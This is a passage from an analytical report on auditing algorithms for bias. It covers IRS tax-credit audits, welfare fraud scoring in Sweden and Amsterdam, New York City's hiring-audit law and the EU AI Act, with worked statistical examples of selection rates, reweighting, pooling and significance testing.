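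It also could not verify the IRS's claim that dishonest tax preparers were partly responsible. The IRS estimated that 26% of EITC claimants who used a high-risk preparer were Black, compared with 20% of all claimants. But SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports in *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, its summary of the working paper, that Black taxpayers received 43% of EITC tax audits. If the IRS had audited only randomly chosen clients of high-risk preparers, the Black share would have been about 26%.

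*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), confirmed that the number of EITC tax audits had fallen. But the IRS had still not defined its process for reducing the racial disparity or set measurable goals. The number of tax audits alone is a poor measure of progress on the disparity. Halving every claimant's chance of a tax audit would cut the lower estimate of the gap from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited.

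Shifting audits from tax credits to business income would require more highly trained examiners, and the IRS has been losing staff. Tax Policy Center (2026) reports that Congress has withdrawn $53 billion of the nearly $80 billion in extra funding it approved in 2022, and that 78% of the cuts fell on enforcement. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and began about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026) reports that audits still fall mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

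Measuring the racial gap again would cost much less than changing whom the IRS examines. The two estimates require only names, addresses and a list of selected returns, which the IRS already has. But researchers would also have to repeat the check against voter records, because a new selection system could change the conditions the estimates depend on.

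## Welfare fraud scores in Sweden and Amsterdam: test results and live use

Welfare agencies learn whether a claim is correct only if somebody checks it. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency checked some claims at random, which let outsiders compare the people its model selected with applicants in general. Amsterdam tested its model on past cases, then found and corrected a bias. When the city tried the corrected model on new applicants, the results were biased against the opposite groups.

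### Flagged and randomly chosen parents in Sweden

Sweden's social insurance agency compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to score applicants for this benefit and investigated those who scored high enough. The agency refused to tell reporters even how many people the model had flagged. But the ISF, which supervises the agency, had obtained data on the model for a critical report in 2018, and it released the data. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms, analysed the data with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

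Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes the method. The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the data show whether investigators found a mistake, deliberate or not, in the application.

The reporters combined the two parts of the data because neither was enough alone. The data on flagged applicants show how often the model's flags were right, but do not cover the people it did not flag. The random sample shows how common mistakes were, but the model flagged only about 0.5% of the 977,730 applicants that year, so a random sample of 1,047 would include about five flagged people. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, which implies about 429,600 male applicants and 548,100 female ones. Dividing the number of flagged people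 in each group by these totals gives the selection rates. Multiplying the totals by each group's mistake rate in the random sample gives the number of people with mistakes, and subtracting those the model caught leaves the false negatives.

The table shows how many times higher each rate was for the group named first.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
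|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The false negative rate was very high for everyone, but higher for men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. Caseworkers who checked a random sample for the agency found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. If a fifth of all applicants made a mistake, 5,082 flags could have caught at most 2.6% of those applicants. The reporters also found that the group named first in each row made up a larger share of the people the model flagged, and of the mistakes it found, than of the mistakes in the random sample.

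The evidence is clearest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them over 1.5 times as often. With a sample of 1,047, men's true share of applicants could be between about 41% and 47%, so the selection ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7. Men's and women's mistake rates could also differ by about 5 percentage points without the sample showing it. But for mistakes to be 1.5 times as common among women, the rates would have to be something like 30% and 20%, and a difference that large is very unlikely given the sample.

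Equal averages don't prove that the model was wrong about the women it flagged, because it flagged only the riskiest 0.5% of applicants, and two groups with the same average can differ at the extreme. Its flags were right almost as often for women as for men, so it seems to have been better at finding women's mistakes than men's. If both sexes made mistakes equally often, a woman who had made one was about 1.4 times as likely to be caught as a man who had. This higher detection rate came with more needless investigations of women who had made no mistakes.

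The two measures conflict for people with a foreign background. Among people who had made no mistakes, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as those with a Swedish background, but flags on people with a foreign background were correct more often. The agency could have defended this result by citing the predictive value, as Northpointe did for COMPAS. It could not defend the results for women this way, because women fare worse than men on both measures.

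### The agency's objections and its own test

After the ISF's report, the agency questioned whether its supervisor had used "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". In 2024 it did not dispute the reporters' calculations, but argued that selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. Lighthouse Reports replies that investigations are invasive and delay people's payments. That seems right, and it applies equally to people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

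The agency had also designed its own fairness test. For each group, it compares the group's share of the random sample with its share of the flagged people. The group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points between the two. If a group fails, the agency compares its share of flagged people with its share of correctly flagged people, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the group also fails this second comparison, the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

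The reporters ran the 2017 data through the test, and the model passed. Only graduates failed the first comparison, because their share had halved, and they passed the second. Both comparisons have very loose limits. In the first, women were 56% of the random sample, and they could have made up 78% of the people the model flagged before men's share halved. Women would then have been about 2.8 times as likely as men to face an investigation. In the second, given the selection gap found in 2017, flags on men would have had to be right about one and a half times as often as flags on women before the difference reached 10 points.

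The label is also a problem because the agency justified the model as a way to fight fraud, but the data record only mistakes. For its public estimates, the agency classed any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule counts nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud, while a four-day cut-off would count just over 6%. The random sample can therefore show that women made no more mistakes than men, but not which applicants committed fraud.

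Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. The welfare agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and the authority closed the case that November because the risks had ended, so it never ruled on whether the model was lawful. The agency said it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to resume, partly because employers now send it records of absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. The reporters' findings cover the model as it was in 2017 because the agency refused to release newer data.

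### Amsterdam's training and test data

Amsterdam built its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications go to investigators. More than half of these investigations had found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including their assets and any earlier benefits but not their gender, nationality or age.

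Amsterdam trained its fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. The labels recorded whether staff considered a case "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was partly subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

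Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The results for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
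| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally. Unlike the false positive rate, this share depends on how many people in the group warrant investigation. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants. An audit on such data gives little information about how many people the model will wrongly flag in a population where most applications are in order.

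Before the pilot, the city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' past decisions, which few agencies do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

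### Correcting the model by reweighting its training data

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by changing the weight of each past case in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 warranted investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. A developer can count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among those who did not warrant investigation, each person with a Western nationality then counts as 0.83 and each person with a non-Western nationality as 1.25. Each group now has the equivalent of 50 people who warranted investigation and 50 who did not, so the model is less likely to associate signs of a non-Western nationality with a need for investigation. The city adjusted its weights in these directions, but only for nationality.

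On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants nearly the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed much more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also grew. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

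Such side effects are common enough that *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, advises developers to check each group's error rates before and after reweighting. It finds that the side effects are worst for small groups in which the outcome is more common, and that measures of equal selection and overall accuracy do not reveal them.

*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included this claim in September 2025, two years after the city had withdrawn the model.

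### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model over a few months in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

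Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city had spent about €500,000. It went back to using caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called "a bit like no decision". The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers' decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

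Bias was one reason to stop. Another was that a model fails at its purpose if it leads to more investigations without improving how they are chosen, even if its mistakes are spread fairly.

### Adjusting test results to the people in live use

An auditor who knows that the test data contain the wrong mix of cases can sometimes correct the estimate of the model's errors without a pilot. Unlike reweighting training data, this correction does not change the model.

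Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of applicants with one employer and 20% of applicants who run a business. Employees make up 80% of the test set, so the model wrongly flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% of the people in it. If live applicants are split evenly between the two kinds, the figure will be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. In general,

live error rate = Σ wₖeₖ

where eₖ is the error rate measured for cases of kind k, and wₖ is that kind's share of live cases. The auditor can get the same answer by giving each test case a weight equal to its kind's live share divided by its test share. With 1,000 test cases, each of the 800 employees counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 people and each of the 200 business owners as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 40 wrong flags in each kind then become 25 and 100, or 125 in 1,000.

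The adjusted figure is less precise because it relies heavily on only 200 business owners. Its 95% interval extends about 2.9 percentage points on either side, compared with about 1.6 for the original 8%.

The same model can appear to disadvantage men in a test and women in live use. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of people who run a business and 5% of those who don't, and these rates are the same for men and women. In the test set, 30% of the men and 10% of the women run a business, so the model wrongly flags 9.5% of the men and 6.5% of the women. Among live applicants, 20% of the men and 40% of the women run a business, so it wrongly flags 8% of the men and 11% of the women.

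Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each kind of case stays the same. If live business owners have more complicated finances than those in the test set, and the model wrongly flags 30% of them, the overall error rate will be 17.5% instead of 12.5%. Narrower categories can help, but only for differences that the auditor has thought of and recorded. Weighting also cannot make up for people who are missing from the test set. Most live applicants in Amsterdam have never aroused suspicion, but the city's past investigations included few, if any, such people.

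### Why Amsterdam's bias may have reversed

The adjustment can test whether the pilot's results could be explained by far fewer people warranting investigation in the pilot than in the test data. If the corrected model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group in data with the mix in the table above, it must have flagged about 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. If these rates stayed the same and only 7% of each group warranted investigation in live use, the model would wrongly flag about 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch ones. The change in mix would therefore have brought back the original bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found the opposite bias.

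Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the city had trained the model on data in which half the cases warranted investigation. This plausibly explains why the model flagged too many people, and a higher threshold would have fixed that. The low threshold doesn't by itself explain why the extra mistakes fell on the opposite groups.

The correction may also have gone too far. A model trained to flag non-Western applicants less often could treat them and Western applicants equally in one set of data and flag too few of them in another. But overcorrection can't be the whole explanation, because the city had not reweighted by sex. The corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often than women on the test data, and this reversed in the pilot.

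Another possibility is that the labels changed. An enforcement officer decided whether each flag in the pilot was justified. If officers were more willing to accept a flag on a man or a non-Dutch applicant, fewer of those flags would count as false, and the model would seem biased against women and Dutch people. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these two groups more often. The match may be a coincidence, or it may reflect something about the applicants.

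Chance is also a plausible explanation for the pilot's gaps, which Lighthouse Reports gives without confidence intervals. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The 95% confidence interval for this gap would run from about −0.3 to 6.9 percentage points, which includes zero. With the same group sizes and relative gap, the interval would exclude zero only if the model had wrongly flagged at least 18% of the men. The comparison by nationality is probably less precise, unless the two groups were of similar size. The city and the reporters also looked at several characteristics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

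Even the success on test data is a little uncertain. When the city reran its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test cases, and the figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same. But if some training cases had ended up in the test set, the model would look better than it was.

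### What a pilot needs in order to check an audit

A pilot can reveal problems that no adjustment of the test data would, because it involves the same kinds of applicants and staff as live use, but it has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between men and women when the rates are 15% and 18.3%, a city would need about 2,000 of each, two and a half times as many people as Amsterdam had. At the pilot's pace, the 12 months that de Koning wanted would have brought in roughly 4,800 to 6,400 more applications, probably enough to determine whether men and women differed by that much. The city could have limited the harm by having investigators review flagged applications without consequences for the applicants, as it had done before the pilot.

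It also matters whether caseworkers independently judge the same applications as the model. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. With both sets of decisions on the same people, the city could have seen whether the model or its caseworkers treated women worse, and it had to choose between them.

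A pilot that follows up only flagged applications will also miss most false negatives. In Amsterdam, benefits staff handled the applications the model had not flagged, and could still refer one to investigators if something looked wrong. If staff also missed a mistake in an unflagged application, it would count as a correct decision. Finding such mistakes requires investigating some unflagged applicants at random, as Sweden's agency did with its 1,047 parents.

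## Hiring software: audits without a record of who would have done the job well

Sweden's welfare agency could learn how common mistakes were by checking a few applications at random. To learn how many good workers its software turns away, an employer would have to hire some of the applicants the software rejected. That is expensive, so performance records normally cover only the people the employer hired. This is an extreme case of selective labels.

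NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, according to its comment on a proposed city rule, published on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)'s *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). If it hired one person for each post, it would have performance records for 3.5% of applications, whereas New York's judges released about 73% of defendants. If 80% of the people hired did well, then without further assumptions, the share of all applications that came from people who would have done well could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

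The few records that exist may also be wrong. Suppose software recommends 100 men and 100 women, the employer hires them all, and 70 of each do well. Supervisors give good ratings to all 70 of those men but to only 56 of those women. The software would appear to be right about 70% of the men and 56% of the women. An employer who trusted the ratings might lower the software's scores for women, although it was equally accurate for both sexes.

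Some developers train hiring models without performance ratings. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics built software that scores applicants on how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. The label therefore records who already works there, and someone from the database counts as an example of whom not to recommend even if they would have excelled at the job.

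### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires a kind of audit that needs no outcome data. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using software to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the software. Enforcement began in July 2023.

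The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio for a group is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436/0.517, or 0.84.

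The law sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that they don't have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Federal guidelines do set a standard, the four-fifths rule. They treat a group as suffering adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The city's example would pass with a ratio of 0.84, even though the gap of 8.1 points is 2.6 standard errors wide and unlikely to be due to chance.

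Some software gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a gap at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's. Holistic AI, a company that audits such software, warned the city of a related weakness when scores cluster around two values.

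### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the software's decisions about real applicants. This requirement is a strength of the law, because Amsterdam's tests on past cases did not predict how its model would treat new ones. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the software before.

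If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any requirements for test data. The published summary only has to give the source of the data and the reason the auditor did not use historical data. The software's vendor may coordinate data collection, and an audit may cover a single region or period with an explanation. Someone with a stake in the audit's result could choose data that produce the result they want.

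Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Because the limit is a percentage, it has little to do with whether the group is large enough to study. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. In another of the city's examples, which has only 168 applicants, the audit includes a group of four men, three of whom score above the median. If the fourth had too, the group's rate would have been the highest, and every other group's impact ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

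The calculations exclude people whose race or sex is unknown, though the summary must include the number of such people. DCWP also forbids auditors to infer race, so they cannot estimate it from names and addresses as the tax researchers did. In the city's first example, 250 people are in the unknown category. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the software rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall below 0.8. The problem can be much larger in practice, since about 60% of the applicants in pymetrics's records had not stated their race.

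### How pooling can hide a gap

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. When the software did not recommend an applicant, the employer was likely to reject them without further consideration.

With all the applications pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the federal limit. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

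Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they tested each position separately. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

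Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can hide a gap even if no job favours Black applicants, as these invented figures show:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
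|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 560 of 700 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 90 of 300 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 1.00 |

Pooling hides the gap in finance because more of the Black applicants apply to the warehouse, where the software recommends most people of either race. Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose the software recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 70% of Black applicants apply for the finance job and 70% of white applicants apply for the warehouse job, the pooled rates are 52% for Black applicants and 68% for white applicants. The impact ratio is then 0.76, although the two groups have equal rates within each job.

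Federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, but DCWP lets employers rely on data pooled from different types of jobs. The city's example merges applications to several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for each position, which would make it much harder to conceal disparities by pooling data.

Their results also show the limits of testing a model before use. An earlier study funded by pymetrics examined seven of the company's models and found that its training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model that selects two groups equally in its training data may not do so among the people who later apply for a particular job.

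The new study covers only one vendor, whose games differ from software that reads résumés, and it has no record of whom the employers hired. It also applies a US legal standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, and more than half gave no country. The adverse impact it counts therefore shows how the software behaved, but not all of it would fall under US law.

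### Chance findings in hundreds of comparisons

Testing each position separately means making many small comparisons, some of which will show a gap by chance. Suppose a position has 30 Black and 30 white applicants, and each has a 50% chance of a recommendation. The impact ratio for Black applicants will fall below 0.8 nearly one time in five. This is why the federal standard also requires statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues calculated

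z = (s₁ − s₂)/√( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, ignoring its sign.

If Black applicants had the same chance of selection as the group they were compared with, about 19 of the 772 positions tested (2.5%) would still show a significant gap against them by chance. That number could be as high as 58, because the comparison is always with whichever of three other groups did best. The researchers found 136 such positions, so chance cannot explain most of them.

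They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of findings that are false. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and keeps every finding up to that rank. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits for the five ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor keeps the first three findings. Without the correction, the fourth would also have counted.

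| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White applicants | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

After the correction, most of the findings for Black and Asian applicants remain, but nearly all of those for Hispanic applicants are eliminated. The correction allows for 5% of the remaining findings to be false, so about four of the 82 for Black applicants may be false.

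The 54 positions that dropped out may still be unfair. For a position with 30 applicants from each group, a gap must reach about 25 percentage points to be significant, even without the correction. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

An auditor with many small positions could compare the groups within each one and then average the gaps. In the warehouse and finance example, the gaps are 0 and 20 points, so the average is 10 points if both jobs count equally. This uses all the data without letting the mix of jobs distort the result. Gaps that favour different groups can still cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also publish the results for the larger positions.

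### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Many employers who use hiring software have no published audit, and it is hard to tell which of them are breaking the law because the law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that a score is one of several equally important factors can decide that the law doesn't apply.

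In a 2024 study cited by Bommasani and colleagues, a team led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others might have been breaking the law, using software outside its scope or using none at all, a problem Wright's team calls "null compliance". The published audits are also probably a favourable sample, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that its software is exempt.

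In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is poor evidence of compliance because its helpline staff correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. Applicants are also unlikely to know how software scored them, so they may not know when they have reason to complain.

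Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that DCWP's enforcement in general will become more aggressive under a new commissioner with more staff and money.

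### What equal selection rates cannot show

Software that recommended applicants by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample. It would pass every audit under Local Law 144, even though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. The audit compares only selection rates, so it doesn't test whether the software chooses well.

The same limitation can conceal discrimination. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a company with a reputation for not hiring women, so only strong female candidates apply. The company then makes sure it accepts men and women at equal rates. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 16 of 20 female applicants could do the job well, and the software recommends half of each group. The impact ratio is 1, but the software must reject at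 least six capable women, while it can recommend every capable man.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also point out that an employer that hired 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants would pass the audit. The audit covers only people who applied, so it leaves out anyone the company's reputation or advertising kept away. DCWP confirms that the law doesn't cover software that employers use to find potential candidates and invite them to apply.

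A low ratio can mislead in the other direction. If a nursing job requires a licence that 60% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's hold, software that selects exactly the licensed applicants has an impact ratio of 0.67. US law therefore treats adverse impact as grounds for an investigation, not proof that an employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order made even this use of the ratio less certain by putting the legal theory behind it under scrutiny.

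Group averages also don't show whether the same people are rejected every time. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendations from the software, more than Bommasani and colleagues would have expected if the decisions had been independent. Many employers buy software from the same few vendors, so one vendor's mistake about a person can lead several employers to reject them. An employer that audits only its own applicants would not see these repeated rejections.

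### The EU's demands on data and accuracy

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the quality of a system's data and its accuracy. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires the developer to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must suit the people the system will be used on and the setting where customers will use it. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions.

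These rules cover problems that Local Law 144 does not address. A developer who tested hiring software on applicants from one country and sold it in another would have to consider whether the test data were representative. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, while New York's audits must leave out anyone who hasn't disclosed their ethnicity.

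But the Act can't supply the missing record of who would have done the job well. A developer could report that its software predicts supervisors' ratings with 85% accuracy, from complete and correctly copied data, even if those supervisors underrated women. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify which outcome a hiring system should predict accurately. For an accuracy figure to be useful, the developer would have to name the label the software predicts, explain whose outcomes are missing and give the results for each group.

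Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues also give. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers and developers should check the date in the current version of the law.

### Fictitious applicants with equal qualifications

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by inventing the applicants. They write résumés that are equally strong on average but differ in a characteristic such as age, send them to employers and count the callbacks. Because the researchers made the qualifications equal, they know that neither age group deserves more callbacks, even though nobody knows how well an invented person would have done the job.

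*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) tested hiring algorithms on data from an earlier experiment of this kind. In that experiment, researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work in shops, offices, cleaning and security. The applicants were aged about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the youngest group and 14% of the other two combined.

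The team trained two kinds of model to predict callbacks, as a company might if it automated its past decisions. They then tried a common way to remove bias, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To check the result, they compared false positive rates. A false positive here is an applicant the model recommends but the employer did not call back, so a higher rate benefits the group.

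With the employers' decisions as labels, the correction seemed to have gone slightly too far. One of the models, a random forest, had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants. But those labels include the employers' discrimination, so an older applicant rejected because of age counts as someone who did not deserve a callback.

To correct the test labels, Sariola and colleagues first estimated how much being young would raise each person's chance of a callback. They gave a model two copies of each applicant that differed only in age. They then changed labels in pairs, removing a callback from a younger applicant and giving one to an older applicant, until the two groups had equal callback rates. Measured against the new labels, the random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and the other model, a neural network, favoured them by 9.5 points.

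The size of this reversal is doubtful. Equalising the callback rates on the full data requires changing about 408 labels in each age group, or 2% of the total. Even if the random forest had recommended all of those people, these changes could shift the gap between the false positive rates by at most 5.5 points, less than the 7.3 points reported. The procedure may have changed more labels than it needed to, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. A shift of 5.5 points could still reverse the gap, from 3.1 points in favour of older applicants to 2.4 in favour of younger ones.

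It is also not certain which labels changed. The aim was to correct the decisions in which age had mattered most, but the published steps select the older applicants for whom being younger would have made the least difference. This discrepancy may be a misprint. Both models were weak, with AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.59, not much better than chance.

A further experiment made Spanish, a skill that employers liked, much more common among younger applicants (90%) than older ones (10%). The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the corrected ones. Correcting the labels reversed the result, but the second figure is hard to interpret because the groups no longer had equal skills, so there was less reason to correct the labels until their callback rates matched.

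Because the applicants are equally qualified, an auditor can also use a simpler test that avoids these difficulties. The auditor runs all the résumés through the software and compares selection rates, without using any employer's decisions. In an ordinary audit, unequal rates might reflect unequal qualifications. Here the researchers have made the qualifications equal, at least for everything on the résumé, so a clear gap is strong evidence that the software treats the groups differently. The method could also cover age, which Local Law 144 does not.

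Auditors who invent applicants to compare still have to judge which comparisons are fair. A 65-year-old would normally have a longer work history than a 30-year-old. Giving both the same few years of experience makes the older applicant look unusual, while giving the older one more experience makes the two unequal. The audit's result may depend on which comparison the auditors choose.

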